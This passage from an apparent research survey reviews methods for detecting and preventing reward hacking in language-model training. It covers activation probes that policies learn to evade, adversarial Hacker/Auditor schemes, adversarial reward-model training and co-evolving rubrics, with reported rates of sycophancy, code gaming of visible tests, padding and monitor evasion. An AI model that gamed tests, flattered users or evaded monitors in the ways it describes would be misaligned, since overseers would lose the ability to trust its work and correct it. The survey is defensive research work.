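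### Training the probe on earlier exploits

If a monitor fails because its training examples do not resemble the policy's hacks, the simplest update is to train it on examples that do. Wong and colleagues trained a new probe, which they call an in-domain probe, on hacks from three unmonitored coding runs. It caught 92% of hacks on a fixed test set, compared with 51% for the probe trained on deception data.

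Fel and colleagues' results suggest refitting can also repair a probe after the policy has trained against it. They penalised Qwen3.5-9B whenever a probe's score suggested it was about to open the forbidden file. Under ordinary training, the policy cheated in every rollout within ten updates. With the penalty, it almost stopped cheating and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. The original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to between 87% and 90% when its score affected only the reward, and to 57% when training could also adjust the model's internal activity directly to lower the score. In both cases, a probe refitted to the trained model was 97% to 98% accurate. The puzzle was easier to solve honestly than the coding problems, which probably helped the penalty work. The researchers also already had labelled examples of the forbidden action for refitting.

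The in-domain probe also suppressed hacking in Wong and colleagues' coding task. *Steering RL Training* had found the same with an earlier probe of this kind. The policy did not learn to hack in any of three runs with a penalty, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. With an artificial monitor that was 90% accurate and made random errors, the policy learned to hack in one run of three. In the later study, an artificial monitor with random errors did better than a probe trained on unrelated data. A real monitor can therefore outperform one with random errors if it has learned from the right exploits, though three runs are too few to be sure.

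The in-domain probe worked less well on new seeds. When the researchers repeated the three runs that had supplied its examples, no run hacked and the probe showed no drift. In seven runs with other seeds, the average drift was −0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as large as the −0.24 for the probe trained on deception data. The new seeds changed little except the order of the problems, but the policy still started evading the probe, although hacking did not take over. Avoiding this would mean doing each run twice, first without protection to collect its exploits and then with a probe trained on them, which Wong and colleagues consider too expensive for most large training runs.

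## Can a detector be trained against a model that looks for exploits?

Wong and colleagues had to train their in-domain probe on examples from three runs in which the policy hacked freely. Another way to get examples is to train a second model to produce exploits while the detector learns to catch them. This also takes an extra training run, but the attacker has to change its exploits as the detector improves, whereas a policy trained without defences can repeat the first exploit that works. Neither the monitors in the previous section nor the coding-hack detector in *hacktrace* (2026) faced such an attacker.

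*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage method called ARA. In the first stage, a Hacker that looks for exploits and an Auditor that detects them train against each other. In the second, the trained Auditor adjusts the rewards in the real training run.

### The Hacker and the Auditor

The Hacker starts as a copy of the model that the developer will later train for real, so that it is likely to find the same exploits. It learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

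R + λ · log A − β · KL

R is the score from a frozen reward model. A is the Auditor's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the answer is genuine. Log A is close to zero when A is close to 1 and becomes strongly negative as A shrinks. The weight λ is 0.5. The KL penalty, with β = 0.1, keeps the Hacker from writing gibberish.

The Auditor is a network of 25 to 50 million parameters. Its input is the 4,096 numbers that the reward model computes just before its final score, not the text of the answer. It learns from examples of genuine answers, which are those people preferred in the original preference data, and examples of exploits, which come from the Hacker. InfoRM also uses a reward model's features, but it flags outliers instead of learning from examples of both kinds.

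### Which of the Hacker's answers are exploits?

The Hacker will sometimes earn a high score by writing a good answer, and an Auditor that learned to reject such answers would punish honest improvement. ARA separates the two cases with three quantities:

- The excess reward G measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the answer that people preferred.
- The alignment C, from 0 to 1, measures how well the answer does what people wanted.
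- The filter S = (1 − C) · G is large only when the excess reward is large and the alignment is low.

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 2.0 and the Hacker's answer 3.5, so G = 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5. If the Hacker's answer is poor, with C = 0.2, then S = 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, which marks it as a likely exploit. If it is good, with C = 0.9, then S = 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, and the high score was mostly deserved.

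The reward alone cannot separate genuine answers from exploits, because the two overlap at high scores. Beigi and colleagues compared 500 genuine answers with 500 known exploits, all of which the reward model had scored above 0.85, and found average scores of 0.91 and 0.89. They had chosen answers with similar scores, which partly explains the small gap. Better evidence comes from a training run that discarded every answer whose reward was more than two standard deviations above the mean. This rule threw away good answers and kept many exploits, so helpfulness reached only 50.3, compared with 76.8 in ordinary training, and the policy still gamed the tests on 46.7% of coding problems.

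On the same 1,000 answers, the Auditor gave the genuine answers an average probability of 0.82 and the exploits 0.19. GPT-4, which read the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

### Keeping the two in balance

If the Auditor improves too quickly, it scores all the Hacker's answers near zero, which gives the Hacker no useful signal about which changes would help. If it improves too slowly, it misses new exploits. ARA has three stabilisers.

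Confidence-gated updates control how fast the Auditor trains relative to the Hacker. For the first 200 steps, the Auditor gets one update for every five of the Hacker's. After that, it trains only while the average probability it gives to the Hacker's recent answers is above 0.5, which means the Hacker is evading detection. Otherwise it stays frozen.

A replay buffer keeps up to 1,000 past exploits that earned a high reward and got past the Auditor. The Auditor trains on a mixture of these and the Hacker's current answers. Without the buffer, the Hacker could switch from flattery to padding until the Auditor no longer detected flattery, then switch back. When the buffer is full, the program deletes the exploits that the Auditor now detects easily. This concentrates training on hard cases but gives less protection against forgetting the easy ones.

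The slow-moving target is a second copy of the Auditor, and it supplies the A in the Hacker's reward. After each update, every weight in the copy moves 0.5% of the way toward the current Auditor's value, so the copy takes about 140 updates to reflect half of a change in the Auditor. This stops the Hacker from learning to exploit quirks that the Auditor has for only a few steps.

### Gating the reward in the real run

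In stage 2 the developer trains the policy on

R × A^γ

where γ sets how harshly the gate treats a suspicious answer. The Auditor gets no further updates. Suppose it gives the exploit from the earlier example a probability of 0.21 and the preferred answer 0.89, and γ is 2. The two stages then rank the answers in opposite ways:

| Answer | Reward model's score | Auditor's probability | Hacker's reward in stage 1 (before KL) | Policy's reward in stage 2 (before KL) |
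|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 3.5 | 0.21 | 3.5 + 0.5 × log 0.21 = 2.72 | 3.5 × 0.044 = 0.15 |
| Genuine | 2.0 | 0.89 | 2.0 + 0.5 × log 0.89 = 1.94 | 2.0 × 0.79 = 1.58 |

The Hacker still receives some reward for an exploit that the Auditor catches, but it would receive more for one that the Auditor misses, so it keeps searching. The policy receives ten times as much reward for the genuine answer. When the researchers trained the Hacker on the gated reward instead, the share of its answers that they could verify as exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44, because the Hacker drifted towards ordinary good answers.

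Like a penalty, the gate has a break-even point. With these scores, the exploit earns a higher reward than the genuine answer if the Auditor gives it a probability above about 0.67 of being genuine. The formula assumes positive rewards. Multiplying a negative score by a small number brings it closer to zero, which would reward the policy for being caught. Standard reward models learn only the differences between scores, so their scores can be negative, and a developer may need to shift them before applying the gate.

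### Results on three known exploits

Beigi and colleagues tested ARA on sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), needless length in summaries, and code gaming (exploiting visible tests instead of solving the problem). They ran each experiment three times. These are the averages for Llama-2-7B in the February 2026 version:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | Code gaming | Coding problems solved |
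|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.2% | 41.3 | 148 | 4.2% | 28.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 76.8 | 347 | 61.3% | 34.2% |
| With KL penalty | 58.3% | 68.2 | 268 | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| InfoRM | 47.2% | 62.1 | 208 | 39.8% | 33.1% |
| ARA | 38.4% | 77.2 | 162 | 19.6% | 35.8% |

ARA kept nearly all the benefits of reinforcement learning and brought sycophancy and length almost back to their levels in the starting model, but code gaming remained nearly five times as common as in that model.

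On Llama-3.1-8B, ARA reduced code gaming from 56.9% to 18.4%, while retraining the reward model reduced it only to 32.3%. A separate detector therefore seems to provide a benefit that corrected scores do not.

The stabilisers helped, but the method did not depend on exact settings. When the researchers shrank the replay buffer from 1,000 exploits to 250, code gaming rose from 18.4% to 25.0%. Enlarging it to 2,000 brought almost no gain. Without the 200-step warm-up, the rate was 25.5%. When they varied the stage 1 settings one at a time, the rate stayed between 17.5% and 29.6%, still below the rate for the retrained reward model. A more evasive Hacker (λ = 1) produced the lowest rate, but the policy then solved 35.8% of problems instead of 38.4%. The researchers seem to have used these same measures to choose the standard settings, so the headline figures are probably a little optimistic.

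### Weak transfer to a different kind of exploit

If the Auditor learned what exploitation in general looks like, it should catch kinds that it never trained on. Beigi and colleagues trained it on one task and tested it on the others. The table gives the AUROC:

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Length | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
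| Code gaming | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

An Auditor trained on sycophancy also detects length exploits, and vice versa. These two kinds of exploit occupy nearly the same region of the reward model's features. An Auditor trained on code gaming and tested on either of the other two, or the reverse, does only slightly better than guessing.

The paper describes the effect on training as weaker but still meaningful, because an Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. The Auditor may have contributed little to that reduction, since Stage 2 also has a KL penalty, which on its own reduced code gaming to 48.5%. With an Auditor trained on length, code gaming was 51.6%, worse than with the KL penalty alone. With an Auditor trained on code gaming, sycophancy was 54.8%, compared with 58.3% for the KL penalty alone.

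The tendency to exploit generalised to new tasks more easily than the ability to detect exploits. A Hacker trained only on code gaming became sycophantic in 58.7% of cases, up from 36.2%. A policy could therefore generalise further than an Auditor trained on past exploits. Training on all three tasks together kept most of the protection, with code gaming at 21.4%, but this requires knowing the tasks in advance.

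### How far ARA adapts during training

Beigi and colleagues contrast ARA with static defences and describe it as "adapting to novel exploitation strategies as they develop during training", but this is true only of stage 1. In the real run, the Auditor is fixed, like the monitors that Wong and colleagues tested.

The researchers froze the Auditor deliberately. They argue that an Auditor trained against a model that learns to evade it should withstand the milder pressure of normal training, and that a changing Auditor would give the policy a moving target. The probes in the previous section lost accuracy as the policy's own activations shifted. ARA avoids this problem because its Auditor reads the activations of a frozen reward model, so its verdict on a given answer never changes and the policy can evade it only by writing different answers.

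The policy may well write answers that the Hacker never tried. The Hacker trained with a KL weight of 0.1 and the policy with 0.05, so the policy can move further from the starting model. Even on the exploits it trained on, the Auditor has an AUROC of about 0.8, which means it rates a random exploit as more genuine than a random genuine answer about one time in five. Reinforcement learning will favour the exploits that the Auditor rates as genuine. If one of them spreads, ARA cannot correct this until somebody notices and repeats stage 1.

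The experiments also cannot show whether ARA finds unknown exploits. The researchers chose three tasks with a familiar exploit and measured only that exploit, so a policy that switched to a different one would have looked well behaved. They checked the genuine examples against ground truth, which is practical for factual questions or code with hidden tests, but developers mostly use reward models where no such check exists.

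The Auditor outputs a probability without an explanation, but the replay buffer would help anyone trying to understand the exploits. The buffer contains answers that fooled both the reward model and the Auditor, and a language model that reads training logs could look for patterns in them.

### A detector that keeps learning in the real run

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) had already taken the step that ARA avoids in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*. They trained a model to play chords live under a melody, but the reward for harmonic coherence led the policy to repeat a few safe chords. A KL penalty did not prevent this, so they added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the policy's chords from those in a dataset of real music. The policy earns an extra reward of −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated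 probability that the policy's chords came from the dataset.

The discriminator trains throughout the run, on a schedule like that of ARA's Auditor. It gets one update per five policy updates for the first 200 steps, and afterwards trains only while the policy's average extra reward is above 1.0 (D of about 0.63). The accompaniments were more varied and more harmonically coherent than those from reinforcement learning without the discriminator, both in simulation and in sessions with 12 expert musicians.

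A detector can keep changing during the real run without ruining it, at least for a small music model. But this detector's task is easier than the Auditor's. It needs no labels, because every sequence from the dataset counts as real and every sequence from the policy counts as fake. Imitating good human work is also most of the goal for chords. In coding, this kind of detector would reduce the policy's reward for finding a better solution than any in the dataset, because that solution would be unusual.

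### Adv-RM: making two reward models disagree

Other researchers use the attacker to repair the reward model, so they need no separate detector during training. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced Adv-RM, which trains an attacking policy against two reward models. R₁ is the target and R₂ is a second opinion, and both are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each prompt, T is the average score that R₁ gives to the starting model's answers. The attacker's reward is

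- R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above T
- R₁ minus a large constant, otherwise

The weight λ is 8 to 12, so the attacker gains most from answers that R₂ scores very low. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 from R₁ and −1 from R₂ gets a reward of 11. An answer that scores 2 from both models is probably just good, and its reward is −18.

The program keeps an attack only if R₁ rates it above T and the disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above normal. It pairs each attack with a good answer from the starting model and labels the attack as worse. It then adds about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data, trains a new reward model from scratch and attacks that model. The attack stopped working after two rounds.

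Disagreement is a useful label only in extreme cases. Its correlation with quality, as scored by a larger reward model, was −0.70 for the attacker's answers but only −0.05 for ordinary ones.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and asked four people to judge the results. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's answer higher than the ordinary one but the human judge preferred the ordinary one.

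| Target | Success, according to people | Success, according to Llama 405B | What the reward model overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | Answers that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% | Nonsense in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 82% | Answers without punctuation |

Human judges found that the best rival attack on any of these models succeeded no more than 24% of the time. The 24% from Llama 405B is a reason for caution about any automated version of this work, because a language model judge seems to have missed most of the failures that people saw in that reward model.

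Policies trained on the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones. In the synthetic test, the best score a policy reached rose only slightly. The main benefit was that training could continue longer without the policy getting worse. The two rounds tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

Adv-RM's attacker may not look for the exploits that matter most. When the researchers simply trained a policy too long on a reward model, its answers were often still good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting, and only about 8% counted as successful attacks. Adv-RM's repairs target cruder failures, such as gibberish. They still seem to help in ordinary training, but adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, probably because the attacks were too alike. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge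 that the method also misses any exploit that both reward models overrate.

### REFORM: steering the text one token at a time

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, which uses a reward model to choose the words of an answer that the same model will score wrongly. This avoids training an attacker by reinforcement learning.

To find bad answers that score well, REFORM starts from a policy trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad answers. At each position, it takes the five most likely next tokens and picks one that gives the partial answer a high reward, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. To find good answers that score badly, it starts from a policy trained on the normal preferences and picks tokens that lower the reward. REFORM labels each answer as good or bad according to which policy wrote it, so nobody has to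 read the answers.

REFORM generates variants of the 5% of training pairs that are already easiest for the reward model, since earlier work had found that these have the most influence on what it learns. It keeps the variants that make the reward model reverse the correct ranking, adds them to the data and retrains the model. This increased one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, while a competing data augmentation method needed 340,296.

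The repaired reward models were generally more robust when another language model padded, misspelled or repeated parts of the test answers, but not when it changed their capitalisation. Accuracy on normal pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

How the researchers updated the reward model mattered far more. When they fine-tuned the existing model on the new examples alone, its accuracy on normal pairs dropped from 68.8% to 51.5%, close to chance. A defence that learns only from the latest exploits can forget almost everything else, which is why ARA replays old ones. Retraining from scratch avoids this, but frequent updates then take a lot of compute.

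The evidence that REFORM prevents reward hacking is weaker than the evidence for Adv-RM. Pathmanathan and Huang stopped reinforcement learning early, so their results do not show how long a policy could train before it learned to exploit the new reward model. They also note that the method cannot generate every possible failure. When they allowed ten candidate tokens instead of five, the method found more bad answers that scored well, but the text became less readable.

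A third study, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), suggests that the usual accuracy tests may understate the benefit of such repairs. The reward model with the heaviest adversarial training did worse than the original on held-out data, but policies trained on it drifted less from the starting model, and a language model judge preferred their answers.

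### The supply of true labels

All these methods need some way to know that an answer is bad without asking a person each time:

| Method | What searches for exploits | How it knows that an answer is bad | When it stops updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARA | A Hacker trained against the Auditor | High excess reward with low alignment | Before the real run |
| Adv-RM | A policy trained against two reward models | The second reward model gives a low score | Before the real run, after two rounds |
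| REFORM | Token-by-token search | A policy trained on reversed preferences wrote it | Before the real run, after one round |
| Wu and colleagues' discriminator | The policy itself | It does not resemble the dataset | At the end of the real run |

Each substitute for correct labels misses some exploits, and those will pass as good answers however long the detector and the model train. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses a more reliable source of labels. It trains a generator to write wrong reasoning steps that a reward model accepts, and a program labels each step by comparing it with a reference solution. This works only for problems that already have a reference solution.

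*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), an essay by Beren Millidge, argues that this limit is fundamental. The policy can get unlimited feedback by querying the reward model, while the reward model learns what people want from a limited stock of labelled examples, and ambiguous cases may have no right answer. Millidge still thinks that training the two against each other is very likely to be part of the solution, because people patching exploits by hand cannot keep up with ever stronger optimisation. Millidge hopes that judging is easier than generating, so that each label improves the reward model more than each reward improves the policy, but expects the approach to work for a while and then fail as optimisation gets stronger.

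The answer depends mainly on how well a detector generalises from each labelled exploit to others. ARA's Auditor learned almost nothing about code gaming from examples of sycophancy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) found that after a reward model was retrained on exploits discovered during an earlier run, the next policy still hacked it, mostly in new ways.

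## Can reward models and rubrics be rewritten as the policy changes?

With co-evolution, a developer can update the evaluator during the real run, either in turn with the policy or at the same time, instead of repairing it only beforehand.

### Refreshing a reward model on current outputs

In the simplest version, the training program regularly collects the policy's latest answers, obtains labels for them and trains the reward model on them before continuing. *CoRe* (2026) applies this to video generation by repeatedly refitting the reward model on the generator's current samples.

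*Cooper* (2025) shows the effect on maths problems. With a fixed reward model, the policy's test accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. When the reward model was trained alongside the policy, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. The policy had reached about the same accuracy with the fixed reward model before the drop, so the main benefit of updating the reward model was avoiding that drop.

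The new answers need labels, which people provide in Christiano and colleagues' method. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe a cheaper method, online AI feedback, in which a language model labels answers sampled from the current policy. The reward model then also learns the labeller's mistakes. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses the task's outcome instead. Its reward model scores the evidence that a policy extracts from long documents, and trains further only on scores consistent with the outcome. This is more reliable than a labeller's opinion, but it only works when someone can check the outcome.

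### What a fixed rubric misses

A rubric is easier to update than a reward model because it is only text. Mahmoud and colleagues (ICML 2026) show that the rewriting has to deal with two separate problems. A judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave out something important.

On medical questions, the weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of three frontier judges on 83% of criteria, while the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the stronger one. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

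Counting false credits requires three expensive judges at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt and sample ten answers to each question. They then compute how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

Δ = average of (ℓ without rubric − ℓ with rubric)

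Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If an answer has ℓ = −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero.

The training judge plays no part in this calculation, so the policy cannot raise Δ just by fooling the judge. In all four main runs, Δ closely followed the frontier judges' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. The weak judge's reward kept rising until the end or almost the end, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose using Δ to decide when to stop training, but it could also be used to decide when to replace a judge. It cannot be used to detect a bad rubric, because a policy can internalise a bad rubric too.

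The stronger judge did not solve the problem of omissions. The three frontier judges preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less factually correct (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

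About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on being correct or avoiding a fault. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. This imbalance correlates with the worse answers but may not have caused them, and each configuration was trained only once.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random part of the rubric at each training step and scoring every answer to a question on what remains, which requires no second model. A template that satisfies the same criteria every time then earns reward less reliably. With fixed rubrics, the study found that the gap between the training reward and an independent measure of quality grew from 29% to as much as 44% on HealthBench's hard questions. The method cannot add criteria that the rubric is missing.

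### A second model that edits the judge's prompt

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, introduced Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), which can add criteria. One language model judges the policy's answers using a rubric in its prompt. Every ten training batches, a second model, the meta reward model, reads a random sample of recent tasks, answers and scores, then rewrites the rubric in three steps:

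1. Analysis: it checks whether the scores look right and whether the policy may be exploiting a loophole.
2. Refinement: for each sampled answer, it writes a revised rubric with new criteria, clearer descriptions or a wider range of scores.
3. Merging: it combines these revisions into one rubric, which the judge uses until the next update.

The policy was Qwen2-1.5B, a very small model, and the judges and meta reward models had 32 or 72 billion parameters. In the main test, the policy trained on about 26,000 essay tasks while MPO revised the rubric 40 times. GPT-4o then compared essays from different policies in 10,000 pairings. Policies trained with MPO beat those trained with fixed prompts, including a prompt written by an expert. The judge's size mattered more than the meta reward model's.

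The reward rose throughout training, partly because the new rubrics had more criteria and higher maximum scores. This makes a sudden jump in reward, which revealed the hacking in *Cooper*, harder to interpret. The essay comparison measured quality, not hacking, so it cannot show whether the analysis step found real loopholes.

### EvoRubrics: training the rubric writer at every step

MPO rewrites the rubric but does not train the meta reward model. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric generator along with the policy. The two share one base model, and each has its own small set of additional weights. At each step, the policy writes several answers to a question and the generator writes several rubrics for it. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer with every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics.

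The generator also trains with GRPO. The reward for a rubric is

r = 0.25 · (discrimination + diversity + alignment + constructiveness)

- Discrimination is the standard deviation of the scores that the rubric gives to the answers.
- Diversity is the average difference in meaning between the rubric's criteria.
- Alignment is the judge's rating of how closely the rubric resembles a reference rubric written in advance.
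- Constructiveness is how much the answers improve, according to the reference rubric, when the policy revises them using the new one.

A rubric that scores four answers 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 has a discrimination of 0.3. One that gives all four 0.9 has a discrimination of zero, so GRPO could learn nothing from it. However, a criterion that rewarded a stock phrase would also discriminate well if half the answers contained the phrase. The alignment and constructiveness terms are meant to prevent this.

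Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 4,000 HealthBench conversations. They also tested a version without the reference rubric, which drops the alignment term and measures constructiveness with the generator's own rubric. These are the results for the 4B model, as percentages:

| Training | HealthBench, hard questions | RaR-Medicine (other medical questions) | FollowBench (general instructions) |
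|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without reference rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

The advantage over fixed rubrics was smaller for the 8B model, which scored 42.3% on HealthBench's hard questions, compared with 38.3% with fixed rubrics. Freezing the generator gave worse results than training it, but better results than fixed rubrics.

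The HealthBench gain is weak evidence against hacking, because DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and testing. A policy that had learned to exploit this judge would have kept its advantage in the test. Each experiment also had only one run.

### RACE: updating the rubric when it stops distinguishing answers

In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (October 2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues examine when to train the policy and when to train the rubric model. They first studied EvoLM, a method from *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* that alternates fixed periods of policy and rubric training. GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all receive the same reward. The share of such groups stayed between 27% and 32% until step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000.

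Identical rewards can mean that the rubric misses real differences or that the answers really are alike. Chen and colleagues' method, RACE, separates these cases for each group of eight answers:

| Rewards in the group | Answers in the group | What RACE does |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | Any | Trains the policy on the group |
| Nearly equal | Different in wording or meaning | Stores the group to train the rubric generator |
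| Nearly equal | Similar in both | Leaves the group out |

A single Qwen3-8B model serves as both the policy and the generator. A frozen Qwen3-1.7B judge scores the answers in both roles. Training switches to the generator once many groups keep getting high, nearly equal rewards, and switches back to the policy when the generator stops improving.

From each stored group, RACE keeps the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, along with the difference between their scores, m_old. The generator writes eight new rubrics for the question, and the judge scores the same two answers with each. If m is the new difference, the rubric's reward is

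m / max(|m_old|, 0.05), limited to the range from −1 to 1

Suppose the old rubric scored the answers 0.82 and 0.80, so m_old is 0.02. A new rubric that scores them 0.90 and 0.86 earns 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. If it swapped the two scores, it would earn −0.8.

This reward teaches the generator to widen the score gaps in the old rubric's ranking, whether or not that ranking was right. If the old rubric scored an exploit slightly above an honest answer, a new rubric gets a higher reward for putting the exploit further ahead. If the old scores were exactly equal, a fixed rule breaks the tie. EvoLM has a similar limitation, since it builds its preference pairs entirely from the policy's own outputs.

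After 500 policy updates, RACE's policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM and 71.0 for fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1. The benchmarks test maths, code, reasoning and knowledge with definite answers, so a policy cannot raise its score by exploiting a judge. The share of groups with identical rewards stayed at 22% to 25% late in training. Switching at fixed intervals instead of when triggered lowered the average to 71.3, so the timing seems to account for much of the gain.

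None of these results measure exploits, and RACE could miss an exploit that the policy already uses in most of its answers. If every answer in a group used the same exploit and looked much the same, RACE would leave the group out of both kinds of training, and the rubric would not change in response.

### Repairing rubrics before training or between stages

A developer can also try to find a rubric's gaps before the policy does. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with up to seven rounds of simulated attacks. In each round, an attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France may only check that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. If a quality judge confirms the defect, a repair model revises the rubric. The program accepts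 the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the change.

The repaired rubrics scored the better of two answers higher 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer. The number of criteria barely grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer rubrics.

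Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies on the rubrics, and these policies led on 13 of 15 quality measures. For one policy, the best rival method won slightly more comparisons than RubricArmor, but RubricArmor won more after the researchers corrected for answer length. They call this indirect evidence of less hacking, because padding answers is a common exploit. Like the Auditor in Adversarial Reward Auditing, the rubric stays fixed once the real run begins.

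Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, revise the rubric between stages of training. They target an error they call vacuous credit, where a judge marks a criterion as met although the answer lacks the required content. To measure it, they used GPT-5.5 to delete everything relevant to the criterion from 1,000 answers that had earned credit. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

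In *MetaRubric*, the judge scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and supports its claims. The criterion gets only the lowest of the three scores, so scores of 1, 0 and 1 give it 0. Between stages, the program gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails, and another model proposes clearer wording. The program accepts new wording only if it improves agreement with a panel of reference judges on held-out answers and a separate review finds that the original requirement has not changed.

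Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, was 6 to 20 percentage points higher with *MetaRubric* than with ordinary GRPO and a fixed judge. Much of this gain did not depend on revising the rubric, since other recent update rules came within two points of *MetaRubric* for all three models without changing the rubric.

### Which studies measured hacking?

Higher benchmark scores can come from better teaching as well as from less hacking. Most of these studies measured only the scores:

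| Method | When the evaluator changes | What stays fixed | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | Every ten batches | The weights of the judge and the meta reward model | Essay quality |
| EvoRubrics | Every step | The judge and the reference rubrics | Benchmark scores |
| RACE | When rewards stop differing | The judge | Benchmark scores |
| RubricArmor | Before training only | The rubric during training | Benchmark scores, some corrected for length |
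| MetaRubric | Between stages | The original requirements | Vacuous credit under a fixed rubric, then benchmark scores |
| EvoRS | Every five steps, if a change passes a test | The judge model | Exploit rates and quality |

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured exploits directly. Its method can revise both the rubric's criteria and how the program calculates the reward. For instance, a criterion against invented statistics may hardly affect an overall quality score, so an answer full of them can still score well. A separate penalty would have more effect.

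Every five training steps, a designer model reads recent answers and their scores, looks for a weakness in the scoring system and proposes several repairs. The program tests each repair on the same answers and adopts the one that best corrects the bad scores without disturbing the good ones. If none helps, it keeps the current system.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on writing and roleplay. Before comparing methods, they defined categories of hacking, which they kept hidden from the designer. This table gives the percentage of outputs that showed hacking:

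| Reward during training | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Two methods with fixed rubrics | 13.8 and 14.7 | 7.4 and 8.5 |
| Two methods that change only the criteria | 11.0 and 10.1 | 9.6 and 8.8 |
| EvoRS | 6.5 | 5.3 |

Policies trained with changing criteria hacked less in writing than those trained with fixed rubrics, but slightly more in roleplay. EvoRS had the lowest hacking rate on both tasks. But the audit could count only the kinds of hacking the researchers had defined beforehand, so it would have missed any other kind.

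Li and colleagues also tested whether the sequence of changes to the reward system matters, or only its final version. They trained a new policy from the start with the final reward system of an earlier run. It scored 60.6 on roleplay, compared with 65.7 when the system changed during training and 60.9 for the untrained model. Fan and Yoon found the same pattern on HealthBench's hard questions, where the policy scored 9.0 with the final rubric, 13.0 with the changing rubric and 8.8 without training.

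So a developer cannot run co-evolution once and reuse the resulting rubric. But these are quality scores, so the reason may not be hacking. Criteria that suit a policy late in training may help little early in training.

### When the evaluator and the policy share an error

The main objection to co-evolution is that the two models may adapt to each other instead of to the task. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that without outside grounding the loop can collapse into shared shortcuts. The danger is greater when both models come from the same base and so start with the same biases, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. It could happen in RACE, where an old rubric's rankings, including mistaken ones, become the target for the new rubric.

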